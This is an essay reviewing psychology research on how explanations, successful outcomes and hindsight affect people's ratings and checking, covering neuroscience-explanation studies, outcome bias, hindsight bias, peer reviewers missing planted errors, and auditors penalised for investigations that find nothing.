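In 2008, a group led by the psychologist Deena Weisberg tested how a useless addition affects people's ratings of explanations. Participants read about psychological findings such as the "curse of knowledge," the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation for this was that people have trouble taking another point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation, that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, only restated the finding. Some participants saw these explanations with an added statement that brain scans had traced the curse to circuits in the frontal lobe. This statement added nothing to the logic of either explanation.

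Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, summarise results from 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it.

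The explanations with neuroscience were also longer, so people might have preferred them for their length. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) varied neuroscience and length separately with 381 people. On a scale from −3 to 3, neuroscience raised the average rating from 0.11 to 0.34, and greater length raised it from 0.12 to 0.34. The two effects were independent. Both were much smaller than the effect of quality, with good explanations averaging 0.58 and bad ones −0.13.

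In the second study, 255 people compared a good explanation with a bad one directly. They generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. In the third study, with 159 people, simple references to the brain did as well as technical jargon.

Later results are broadly similar. In an online study by Väth and colleagues, 430 people gave 1,624 ratings, and adding neuroscience to explanations raised their ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Unlike the 2008 study, it found no clear sign that neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations more than those of good ones. Some experts in neuroscience and related fields still gave high ratings to explanations that only restated the result.

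The same researchers also collected ratings of the curse-of-knowledge explanations from 887 biology and biochemistry students in lectures between 2008 and 2022. On a scale from −2 to 2, the students rated the good explanation 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it. That result comes from a single item, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students. Items also varied a great deal in the online study, so a study using only a few could easily give an unrepresentative result.

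Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that adding neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople. It affected their satisfaction and sense of understanding more than their jury verdicts or their judgments of how convincing something was. An addition that makes an explanation more pleasing may therefore do less to change a decision. An early study reported that pictures of brains made research more persuasive, but Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten further experiments and found little or no effect.

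### When satisfaction is a good guide

People in these studies consistently preferred good explanations, which is evidence that satisfaction is not arbitrary. *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) reviews other research, which finds that people favour explanations that are simple, cover more of the evidence and fit what they already know. These can be sensible reasons to believe an explanation.

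*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) also lists several less defensible preferences, including for longer explanations and for ones that attach an empty label to the thing being explained. People also like explanations that give natural phenomena a purpose they don't have.

How much this matters depends on the explanations people usually encounter. Nguyen cites a Bayesian analysis by Reber and Unkelbach, who concluded that fluency is a useful guide to truth when people encounter more true statements than false ones, and that it becomes more reliable as the share of true statements rises. Similarly, a reviewer can reasonably give some weight to clear writing from colleagues who write clearly only about things they understand.

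The neuroscience experiments also tested an easier skill than the one evaluators often need. Their good explanations gave a mechanism, and their bad ones repeated the result. None of the four versions gave a plausible but false mechanism. The note on the JSON bug named a specific cause, so it resembled a good explanation in form. A reader who could spot every circular explanation in these experiments might still have accepted the note.

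### Explanations from experts and novices

An explanation can also change what people think of the person giving it. Tešić and Hahn studied this in five experiments with short scenarios about real events. In one, the claim was that quarantines had ended the Black Death. The explanation added that people avoided the infected and stayed at home, while those with money left for the countryside.

In the first experiment, 130 people read the claims with no named speaker. Their average confidence was 59% without explanations and 70% with them. In the second, 52 people read the claims in a conversation and also rated the speaker. Explanations raised the speaker's rated reliability from 45% to 58%, and also raised confidence in the claims.

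People might have copied one rating into the other, so in the third experiment the researchers asked each of the 121 participants for only one. Explanations still raised both ratings. In the last two experiments, the researchers described the speaker as either an expert or a novice. For example, the Black Death claim came from either a senior researcher at an institute for global health or a high school student. The first of these experiments, with 161 people, was too small to show whether the speaker changed the explanation's effect, so the researchers repeated it with 959.

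| Speaker | Confidence in the claim alone | Confidence with an explanation | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 49.0% | 60.3% | 11.3 |
| Expert | 64.8% | 70.0% | 5.2 |

The explanation raised confidence about twice as much when it came from a novice as when it came from an expert. It brought confidence in the novice most of the way to the level of confidence in an expert who explained nothing. A difference remains when the averages are converted to odds to allow for confidence in the expert having less room to rise. The explanation multiplied the odds by about 1.6 for the novice and 1.3 for the expert.

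A likely reason is that an explanation shows the speaker knows something about the subject, which listeners already assume of an expert. In the second experiment, perceived reliability statistically accounted for about 90% of the effect of explanations on confidence. But people could also trust a speaker because they already believe the claim. The third experiment shows some sign of this. Of the 30 people who rated the speaker after reading an unexplained claim about vaccines, 11 wrote that it matched what they already knew, and those 11 rated the speaker's reliability at 86% on average.

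Tešić and Hahn suggest that irrelevant neuroscience may work in a similar way, by making an explanation seem to come from an expert. Plain references to the brain, which a novice could easily have written, did as well as jargon, and this is slight evidence against their suggestion. But even a plain mention of the brain might make people think a scientist was involved.

The increases in confidence may have been justified. A student who can describe how quarantines worked has probably read more about them than one who only asserts that they did. Earlier raters had also judged all five explanations good, with average scores between 5.1 and 6.4 out of 7. The experiments cannot show what a bad explanation would do, or whether people can tell a false explanation from a true one. The worry for an evaluator is that explanations may add the most confidence when they come from the people whose claims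 most need checking.

### Asking the next question

All these experiments measured ratings. The researchers did not record whether people who thought they understood a zipper were less willing to examine one (Rozenblit and Keil), whether satisfied readers looked for a better explanation (the neuroscience studies), or whether confident participants looked anything up (Tešić and Hahn). They also didn't vary whether a piece of work had succeeded, so their results are about the effects of explanations in general, not their effects after a success.

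Two other lines of research come closer to measuring whether people stop inquiring. *Motivated to learn* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2022) reports five studies of what makes explanations satisfying and what people want to know afterwards. People were more satisfied when they thought they had learned something useful, and more satisfied people were more curious about related questions. If satisfaction simply ended inquiry, they would have been less curious. But satisfaction was only tenuously related to how much people had learned, as measured by tests. Satisfied people may therefore keep inquiring in directions that only feel productive.

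Frazier, Gelman and Wellman (2009) studied how children react to adults' answers to their questions. They analysed recorded conversations in which six children aged two to four asked how or why something happened, then ran a laboratory task with other preschool children. Children more often agreed or asked a follow-up question when the adult gave an explanation, and more often repeated the original question or offered their own explanation when the answer explained nothing.

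This study measured behaviour, and it partly supports Nguyen. The children persisted with a question when they had no explanation and tended to drop it when they got one. But they stayed interested in the subject, whereas they might have lost interest if the explanation had made it a lower priority for them.

Their follow-up questions may not have been checks either. A child who hears that the street is wet because it rained, and then asks why it rains, has accepted the first answer and is building on it. An evaluator who accepts a false diagnosis can likewise ask how the part became faulty and whether other parts have the same fault. An experimenter who counted questions would record a lot of inquiry, even though the evaluator never tested whether the part was faulty.

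## The same decision judged after success and after failure

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) varied only how a decision turned out, whereas the experiments on zippers and neuroscience varied explanations and involved no successes or failures.

Their best-known case concerns a 55-year-old man who has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The researchers chose the 8% figure after a pilot study so that the decision would seem difficult.

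Twenty students each rated the decisions in 15 medical cases, including both versions of this one, which the researchers placed far apart in the list. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded the students to judge the decision itself and "the quality of thinking that went into it". The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

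The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to affect such ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, though these seven had rated successes higher on average. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

### Seeing one outcome or both

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their hypotheses and analysis plan, then repeated the bypass case online with 692 people (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*). Each person saw only one version. As in 1988, the patient made the decision instead of the physician in some versions. In the table, d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings (not the d′ of signal detection theory).

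| Study | Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Outcomes affected ratings more in the replication than in the 1988 experiment, and a likely reason is that each participant in the replication saw only one version of a case. Seeing both versions makes it obvious that only the outcome differs. It also lets people repeat their earlier rating. Students in the 1988 experiment gave matching cases the same rating 46% of the time, and many said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it. Most evaluators see only one outcome, as a manager does when reviewing a finished project,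 so the replication's larger figures are probably the better guide to everyday evaluation.

The design may not account for the whole increase, and Aiyer and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two sets of figures. Their participants were also not students, and they had to correctly answer whether the operation had succeeded before rating the decision. That question may have drawn their attention to the outcome or suggested that they should consider it in their ratings.

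Most of the online participants thought that the outcome should count. Asked whether to take it into account, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), every group averaged above 4. The 1988 students had rated both versions before they were asked this question, which may have made it easier to see the outcome as irrelevant. Only 44 of the online participants said that outcomes should not count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure (1.71 against 0.96, d = 0.64). With so few people, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1.

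A few people broke their own rule, but most didn't hold that rule. Whether the majority made a mistake depends on whether they could learn anything about the decision from its outcome.

### When the outcome is evidence

Baron and Hershey agree that outcomes are often evidence, because an evaluator who knows only part of what the decision-maker knew can learn something about the rest from the result. Suppose half of all physicians are careful and operate only on patients whose real risk of dying is 4%, while the other half accept patients whose risk is 12%, so that the overall risk is 8%. A death then lowers the chance that a physician is careful from 50% to 25%, while a success raises it only to 52%. An evaluator who reasoned this way would be right to think less of the physician after a death.

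To show a bias, experimenters have to tell the evaluator everything the decision-maker knew. Otherwise, the outcome could be evidence of what else the decision-maker knew. The bypass case gives the death rate for the operation, but the physician could have known something more about this patient. In both studies, the outcome affected ratings more when the physician decided than when the patient did, as one would expect if some raters suspected that the physician knew more.

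Baron and Hershey designed three further experiments to deal with the problem. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. The researchers told 40 participants that a fair roulette wheel would settle the gamble and that he knew nothing they didn't. On a scale that now ran from −30 to 30, they rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, although the result of a fair spin is no evidence about his reasoning. Ratings differed even when he took the $200. Participants rated that choice 15.1 if they learned that he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if they learned that he would have won, although he received $200 either way.

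Another experiment, with 29 participants, used medical decisions again. The physician now made the decision but didn't perform the operation, had no say in who did, and knew nothing that the participants didn't. The researchers counted ratings only from people who said that outcomes should not affect their ratings. Success still raised the ratings, but by just 2.9 points on the 60-point scale, which was barely statistically significant. Participants also predicted that physicians whose patients did well would be slightly more competent in future.

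In the last experiment, 111 students each imagined that a classmate was choosing a deck of cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix of red and black. In two of the four versions, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one, winning both times in one version and losing both times in the other.

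Switching was a better decision after a loss than after a win, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, while a red card is a reason to draw from it again. But participants judged the classmate more favorably after the wins. After the wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. After the losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The rest did not change their minds.

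This result is the hardest to explain as sensible learning from outcomes, because the classmate who won had made the worse choice. The researchers also measured willingness beforehand, so they could see that winning raised it and losing lowered it. The two bypass studies can't show whether success made the physician look better or death made him look worse, because neither included people who rated the decision without knowing the outcome.

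Some participants may not have believed what the researchers told them about the decision-maker's knowledge. Baron and Hershey reply that this would also be a bias, unless the participants had a good reason for their disbelief. However, the experiments that best answer the objection were small, and Aiyer and colleagues did not repeat them. Their large study used the bypass story, in which the outcome could reveal the most about the decision. The evidence that people judge by outcomes is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much of this is a mistake.

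Hershey and Baron later criticised other researchers' work on judgment by outcomes for not establishing that such judgment was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that researchers can study how people use outcomes without settling that issue. Researchers can likewise study whether people check successes less without settling whether doing so is a bias.

### Why outcomes affect ratings

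Baron and Hershey suspected that an outcome draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. When a patient dies, the risk of death comes to mind more easily than the years he might have gained. They had 41 people rate how important various arguments were for each decision. When physicians decided on surgery, people rated arguments for the decision as more important after a success. Arguments for the decision did not gain importance when patients decided or in cases about diagnostic tests. Outcomes still affected how people rated those decisions, so attention can explain only part of the effect.

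The replication gives a small hint in the same direction. When participants explained their ratings, some raised ethical concerns, mostly that the patient should have made the decision. In the physician versions, 29 people raised such concerns after a failure and only 16 after a success, although the physician had made the same decision for the patient in both.

Other people seem to treat luck as a personal quality. One participant wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". In the card experiment, few people knowingly relied on outcomes. Many wrote that everything was luck, and only one of those whose willingness followed the outcome gave the outcome as a reason.

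### Hindsight bias

In the gambling experiment, participants knew the odds. Evaluators usually have to estimate them, and knowing the result can distort the estimate. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) demonstrated this with short accounts of obscure events. One was about a British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some participants read the account without an ending. Others read it with one of four endings, such as a British victory or a stalemate, which the experimenter presented as what had really happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

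In Fischhoff's study, people who read about a conflict without learning how it ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, across four events, people rated an ending as more likely when they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Fischhoff called this tendency "creeping determinism", though only about 2% of the people who knew an ending said it had been certain.

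The ending also changed which facts readers thought mattered. Readers rated how relevant it was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who believed that the British had won rated it 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, an evaluator who reads a rationale after a success may think that the considerations it mentions were obviously the ones that mattered.

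Fischhoff recognised that people can learn from an outcome. Someone who knew of four identical campaigns, two of which the Gurkhas had won, would have reason to raise the Gurkhas' chances above 50% after learning of another Gurkha victory. He therefore ran a second experiment in which people knew the ending but had to answer as if they didn't, so anything it had taught them should not have affected their answers. Their estimates of that ending's likelihood still rose by 9.2 points on average. In a third experiment, people who knew the ending guessed how other students had answered without knowing it, and overestimated by 8.7 points.

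*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats hindsight bias as a failure to realise how much an event has changed one's view. People can have this bias even when the change is an improvement. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes research in which people learned the true values of some objects. They then remembered their earlier estimates as more accurate than they had been, but they also made better estimates for new objects.

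FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's result and two failures. The success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found d = 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no reliable difference, with a pooled estimate of d = 0.12. Both failed attempts also studied depressive symptoms, so they may not be fully independent.

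Research findings are closer to what evaluators judge, because they come with a method that can be good or bad. In 1977 Slovic and Fischhoff had people read descriptions of experiments. Some were told the results, while others considered the same results only as possibilities. Those who were told found the results less surprising and thought they were more likely to recur if the experiment were repeated. The 2021 replication confirmed this with 608 people and an effect size of d = 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

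The bias may be weaker among researchers looking at their own work. Mark Rubin describes a survey in which Blank and colleagues asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results had been. Presenters who had registered their plans in advance had a written reminder of what they had thought, so they should have been less prone to hindsight. Their answers were no different from the other presenters', and Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. But the presenters were reporting their own impressions, and nobody compared those impressions with what they had expected at the time.

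Fischhoff thought that hindsight could stop people from learning. He argued that people use past events to test their ideas about the world, and that if they underestimate how surprising an event was, their ideas pass too easily. This is a direct argument that knowing the result weakens testing, but his experiments measured only people's estimates, not how they tested their ideas.

### Explaining a result makes it seem likelier

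Explaining why something might happen can make people think it is more likely, an effect psychologists call explanation bias. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which people read psychiatric case histories and wrote explanations of why the patient might later have done something, such as commit suicide. Afterwards they thought the event was more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical.

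People can keep believing a conclusion after the evidence for it is discredited, an effect known as belief perseverance. In 1980 Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave some people data suggesting that taking risks made someone a better firefighter, gave others data suggesting the opposite, and had them explain why. People went on believing the conclusion they had explained even after they were told the data were fake. In a later study, such beliefs were still stronger a week afterwards.

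Some of this persistence is understandable, because losing the data does not refute a good explanation of why bold firefighters would save more lives. But each group had looked only for reasons on one side. Similarly, a programmer who learns that a passing test was faulty may keep believing the diagnosis that came with the patch.

Hirt and Markman review two accounts of why this happens. In the first, people easily recall the reasons they have just produced and mistake this ease for probability. In the second, people who explain an outcome temporarily assume it is true, then search for and interpret evidence under that assumption. The second account implies that explaining a result changes how people check it, but the evidence Hirt and Markman cite for the bias consists mostly of judgments of likelihood.

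Evaluators more often receive an explanation than write one. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) cites two studies in which people were given explanations. In one, Wong had people read descriptions of 12 studies of teaching, with either the real result or its opposite, and found that results seemed more obvious when an explanation came with them. In the other, people heard about someone who overslept on the day of an important meeting. They were less surprised when told that a power cut had stopped the alarm than when they had to think of a reason themselves. So an explanation may make a result seem natural even when readers did not have to work it out, although neither finding shows how readily people would give the explanation up.

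Masnick and Zimmerman (2009), in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to predict a study's result before reading a report of the study. They rated the study's methods more highly when the result matched their prediction. Adding an explanation changed how obvious and interesting the findings seemed, but not how people rated the methods. This is evidence against the idea that a plausible explanation makes people less critical of how a result came about. However, a result that matches a reader's prediction is not quite the same as a success, and a study of 94 people could easily miss a small effect.

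### Asking for another explanation

If explaining one outcome makes the others harder to imagine, explaining a second one should reduce hindsight bias. Slovic and Fischhoff asked some of the people who knew an experiment's result to explain how it could have come out the opposite way. This reduced the bias but did not remove it.

In three experiments, Hirt and Markman had people explain either one or two hypothetical outcomes before judging what was likely. Explaining any plausible second outcome reduced the bias, even if it was not the opposite of the first, apparently because it led people to think of further possibilities on their own. For example, someone who explains why a pupil's marks might improve in a new class, and then why they might stay the same, may go on to consider that they could fall.

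Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Munnich and colleagues describe another experiment that used the war with the Gurkhas. People who had to give two thoughts about how the war could have ended differently considered the alternative ending more likely, but those who had to give ten considered it less likely. Presumably the second group struggled to reach ten and took the difficulty as a sign that the ending was far-fetched. An evaluator using this technique should probably think of only one or two realistic alternatives.

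Munnich and colleagues tried to measure the effects of results and explanations together, with 112 people online and 166 psychology students. Participants read about four real studies, including one on whether watching television delays toddlers' speech. One group explained why a certain result might occur, without knowing that it had occurred. Another learned the result and explained it, and a third read both the result and a ready-made explanation. Everyone then explained how the study could have come out differently and rated how likely the actual result was to recur if someone repeated the study.

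The researchers expected the third group to be the most biased, but found little difference between the groups. They compared how likely people thought a result was to recur, and only one of eight comparisons showed a reliable difference. In that one, people who read an explanation were less confident than those who had written their own. The researchers suggest that explaining an alternative had removed the bias in all three groups, but they couldn't confirm this because everyone had explained one. Every group also either wrote or read an explanation of the actual result, so the study could not show what happens when people learn a result without any explanation.

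### Ratings where there was nothing to check

Researchers in all these studies recorded opinions about quality, likelihood or surprise, but none measured how hard people looked for mistakes. Baron and Hershey gave participants all the relevant facts in a short paragraph so that the outcome would add no useful information. This left no room for the planted errors that a test of checking needs.

The card experiment came closest to measuring behaviour, because participants said whether they would let another person make their next two choices, and at what price. Someone who does so after two lucky wins has accepted that person's judgment on poor evidence. But the participants had no records to consult and could not inspect the mystery deck, so the experiment can't show whether they would have skipped an available check.

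Baron and Hershey mention checking once, in passing, when they observe that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. They treat this as part of a reasonable habit, since a bad result is often a sign of a bad decision when little else is known. But it also means that people may never hold the inquiry that could expose a bad decision with a good result.

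## Reviewers and auditors: are welcome results checked less?

Journal referees and auditors are supposed to examine work regardless of how it turned out, so they are a good group for testing whether people check good results less. Some experiments on referees also used planted errors, which the studies of outcome bias lacked.

### A made-up trial with two endings

Emerson and colleagues (2010) wrote two versions of a report on a clinical trial that never took place. In both, 3,308 patients received antibiotics before surgery, and half continued to receive them for another 24 hours. One treatment led to fewer infections in the positive version, while neither did better in the no-difference version. The versions were otherwise identical, including the same five errors. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the team chose a question that surgeons were still debating so that both answers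 would be equally likely to affect patient care.

Two orthopaedic journals, *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, sent the report to 238 reviewers. Each received one version at random, and 210 returned a review. The reviewers knew they might get a test manuscript that year, but not which one it would be.

| | Positive version | No-difference version |
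|---|---|---|
| Errors reported, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Score for the methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Recommended publication, both journals | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Recommended publication, *Bone and Joint Surgery* | 98% | 71% |
| Recommended publication, *Clinical Orthopaedics* | 97% | 90% |

Reviewers of the positive version reported about half as many errors as reviewers of the no-difference version and scored the methods higher, although the methods sections were identical. Seth Leopold, who presented the study, told Science News that even reviewers who found the no-difference result too dull to publish should have given the methods the same score. The result could hardly have affected their scores if they had judged the methods before seeing it, as reviewers at some journals now do.

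A positive result multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 20.4 at *Bone and Joint Surgery* (plausible range 2.6 to 161.7) and by 3.4 at *Clinical Orthopaedics* (0.6 to 18.2). In an abstract for the Peer Review Congress, a conference on research about journals, the team concluded that the bias was present at one journal but not the other. The figures don't quite support this, because the ranges overlap so much that the journals may not differ at all. Many of the reviewers also worked regularly for both.

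Reviewers might have had a good reason to check the no-difference version more closely, since a badly run trial can hide a real difference, for instance if staff fail to record infections. But faults can also produce a false difference, and this trial was large enough to detect a real difference.

It is less certain that reviewers of the positive version overlooked the errors. The researchers could count only the errors that reviewers wrote down, and a reviewer who recommends rejection has more reason to list faults. Suppose that reviewers who recommended publication reported 0.41 errors on average, whichever version they read. The 20% who wanted to reject the no-difference version would then have had to report about 2.6 errors each to bring that version's average up to 0.85, which is quite possible. In that case, the disappointing result would have made a minority look harder, or at least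 write more, while the other reviewers checked equally badly whichever version they read.

In another experiment, 119 reviewers received a paper supposedly written by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, again with five planted errors (Medical Xpress, 2016). When the names were visible, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% when they were hidden. Reviewers who saw the names also rated the methods more highly, but the number of errors found did not differ. The error count matters more than the scores here because reviewers can become more generous without checking any less.

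Reviewers may also check more without becoming stricter. In a survey of reviewers for an emergency medicine journal, presented at the same congress as Emerson's trial, 85% said they would read an article more carefully if its author owned stock in a company with an interest in it. Most respondents said their recommendation would stay the same. The reviewers were only predicting their own behavior, and half of those invited did not respond.

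### Earlier and later evidence

Mahoney ran a similar experiment in 1977, which Boudreau (2026) examines in detail in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*. Mahoney sent a psychology paper to 75 referees, and 67 returned reviews. The theory and methods were the same in every version, but the results supported the paper's hypothesis in some and contradicted it in others. The paper also contained a deliberate internal inconsistency. About 31% of referees noticed it when the results supported the hypothesis, and about 71% when they contradicted it.

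The difference is large, but Mahoney divided the 67 reviews among five versions, so the percentages represent only about four and ten people. Boudreau also points out that psychologists disagreed about the hypothesis that rewards undermine people's interest in a task. Some of the referees would have welcomed the negative result.

Later evidence on reviewers' preferences is weaker. Elson, Huff and Utz added a fake abstract to the submissions for a 2015 psychology conference and obtained reviews from 127 people. An abstract with a statistically significant result scored about one point higher out of ten than the same abstract without one. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, notes that reviewers had at most 300 words to judge, so they may have relied on the result because they had little else to go on. But they belonged to a group unusually aware of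 the bias against null results, so the effect could be larger elsewhere.

*Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real submissions and found no statistically significant difference in publication rates between positive and negative studies. After adjustment for quality and other features, the odds of publication were 1.3 times as high for positive studies, with a plausible range from 0.87 to 1.96, which is compatible with no preference or a fairly strong one. Neither study counted errors, so reviewers in both may have preferred positive results and still checked them just as carefully.

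### Most errors get through either way

Reviewers of Emerson's no-difference version reported 17% of the planted errors, compared with 8% for the positive version. A disappointing result roughly doubled the number reported, but most errors went unreported in both versions.

A study at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 of the journal's reviewers three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the papers had been accepted for publication before the researchers added the errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

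Some of these reviewers received training after the first paper, either in person or through a self-study package, but the training made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and likewise concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

Requiring reviewers to sign their reports doesn't seem to help much either. In a 1998 trial at the *BMJ* that Boudreau describes, reviewers found about two of eight planted errors whether or not they had to sign and whether or not they knew who wrote the paper.

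Reviewers who find few of a paper's errors can still reach a sound verdict. In another experiment from 1998, reviewers for an emergency medicine journal missed 68% of the ten major errors in a fake migraine trial, yet only 15 of the 203 recommended accepting it. Boudreau argues that a journal using several reviewers would almost certainly have rejected the paper. One fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, so a reviewer who finds one has little reason to look for more.

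It is hard to tell whether reviewers reject a paper because they find errors or find errors because they want to reject it. In Schroter and colleagues' study, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted that its method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. The error was a good reason to reject the paper, but reviewers who already disliked it may also have searched harder for a reason. The same doubt applies to Emerson's reviewers, although the researchers in that study assigned the paper's result at random, so they know it came before the reviewers' judgments.

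### Waiting for a strip to turn green

Reviewers usually have little personal stake in a paper's result. Ditto and Lopez (1992) gave people a strong one by telling them that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes how participants put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the same result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

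People with good news accepted it sooner and were less likely to test themselves again. Ditto and Lopez called this pattern motivated scepticism.

They found something similar when people judged a student's intelligence from very unfavorable information on cards, which they turned over one at a time. People who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while people who liked the student kept going, apparently hoping for something better.

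Wrongly telling someone they are healthy can do more harm than wrongly telling them they are ill, because they may go without treatment, whereas a person wrongly told they are ill will probably learn of the mistake at the next appointment. The stopping rule weighs the chance of a mistake against the harm it does, so this greater harm is a reason to check good news.

Most people expect to be healthy as well as wanting to be, so a person who retests only after bad news could be reasoning well. Suppose 5% of people have a deficiency and a real test gives the wrong answer to 10% of people, whether they have it or not. An all-clear would then be wrong less than 1% of the time, but a result showing the deficiency would be wrong about 68% of the time.

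To separate the effect of wanting a result from the effect of expecting it, an experimenter has to vary the two independently. One way is to tell some participants that the deficiency is rare and others that most people have it, then give half of each group good news and half bad. If participants recheck whichever result is surprising, their expectations are enough to explain the rechecking. If they recheck bad news more even when they had reason to expect it, their wishes must matter too.

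Emerson's experiment also leaves open why reviewers were less critical of the positive version. They may have been pleased to see a treatment work, or they may have expected a large trial in a good journal to find something. For an evaluator, a project's success is usually both welcome and expected too, since people seldom start projects they expect to fail.

### Auditors who check and find nothing

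Auditors can have a reason to stop checking regardless of what they believe. They look for misstatements (errors or fraud) in a company's accounts. When something looks odd, a junior auditor can investigate, but this takes time, can strain relations with the client and usually turns up an innocent explanation.

Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, asked superiors to evaluate a junior auditor's investigation. The investigation was identical and appropriate in every case, but the junior found a misstatement in only some of them. Superiors gave lower ratings when the junior found nothing. Juniors who consulted their superiors along the way received better ratings, but still received lower ratings if they found nothing. Auditors in the field expected their superiors to judge them this way.

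This is the same outcome bias as in the bypass experiments, except that the decision being judged is the decision to check. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) found it again in three studies in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, a replication with the same title as the original paper. They suspected that superiors were really objecting to the cost, because investigations tend to put an audit over budget, so they had the budget file state that the extra hours came from appropriate scepticism. Ratings still depended on the outcome. The conference paper *A Matter of Perspective* reports more success in reducing the effect with perspective-taking, in which evaluators consider the situation from another person's point of view.

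Such ratings could discourage worthwhile checks. Suppose one odd figure in ten hides a misstatement, an investigation takes five hours and always finds it, and missing it loses the firm 100 hours. Investigating avoids an average loss of 10 hours, so it saves the firm five hours on average. But if a junior's rating rises by one point after a misstatement and falls by half a point after an innocent explanation, each investigation lowers it by an average of 0.35 points. An auditor who lets the figure pass might therefore be responding to the ratings, even if they look complacent.

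### Rewarding the check itself

The natural remedy is to hold auditors accountable for how well they investigated instead of for what they found. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes experiments in which Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tried a version of this. They gave 112 auditors with three to five years' experience a case containing a warning sign. Half first read that they had earlier been rewarded for a reasonable investigation that had cost money and found nothing.

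The reward backfired, making auditors who had received it less likely to act on the warning sign. Their answers to a questionnaire suggested that the reward had surprised them, and Brazel thinks they felt lucky and decided to "quit while they were ahead". Success seems to have reduced checking here too, but because the auditors had something to lose and didn't want to risk it, not because they had become more confident in the accounts.

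In a second experiment, 36 auditors reacted the same way, but 52 graduate students became more likely to follow up after a reward, which had not surprised them. The researchers concluded that working auditors had learned from experience not to expect a reward for an investigation that finds nothing.

The third experiment tested a more lasting change. Among 71 accounting students, those who read that their supervisor consistently supported such investigations identified and pursued more warning signs. This is the best evidence here for rewarding process, but the students had not yet learned to fear a penalty. It is less clear whether a supportive supervisor would have the same effect on auditors with years of contrary experience, and the backfiring reward suggests that they would need a lot of convincing.

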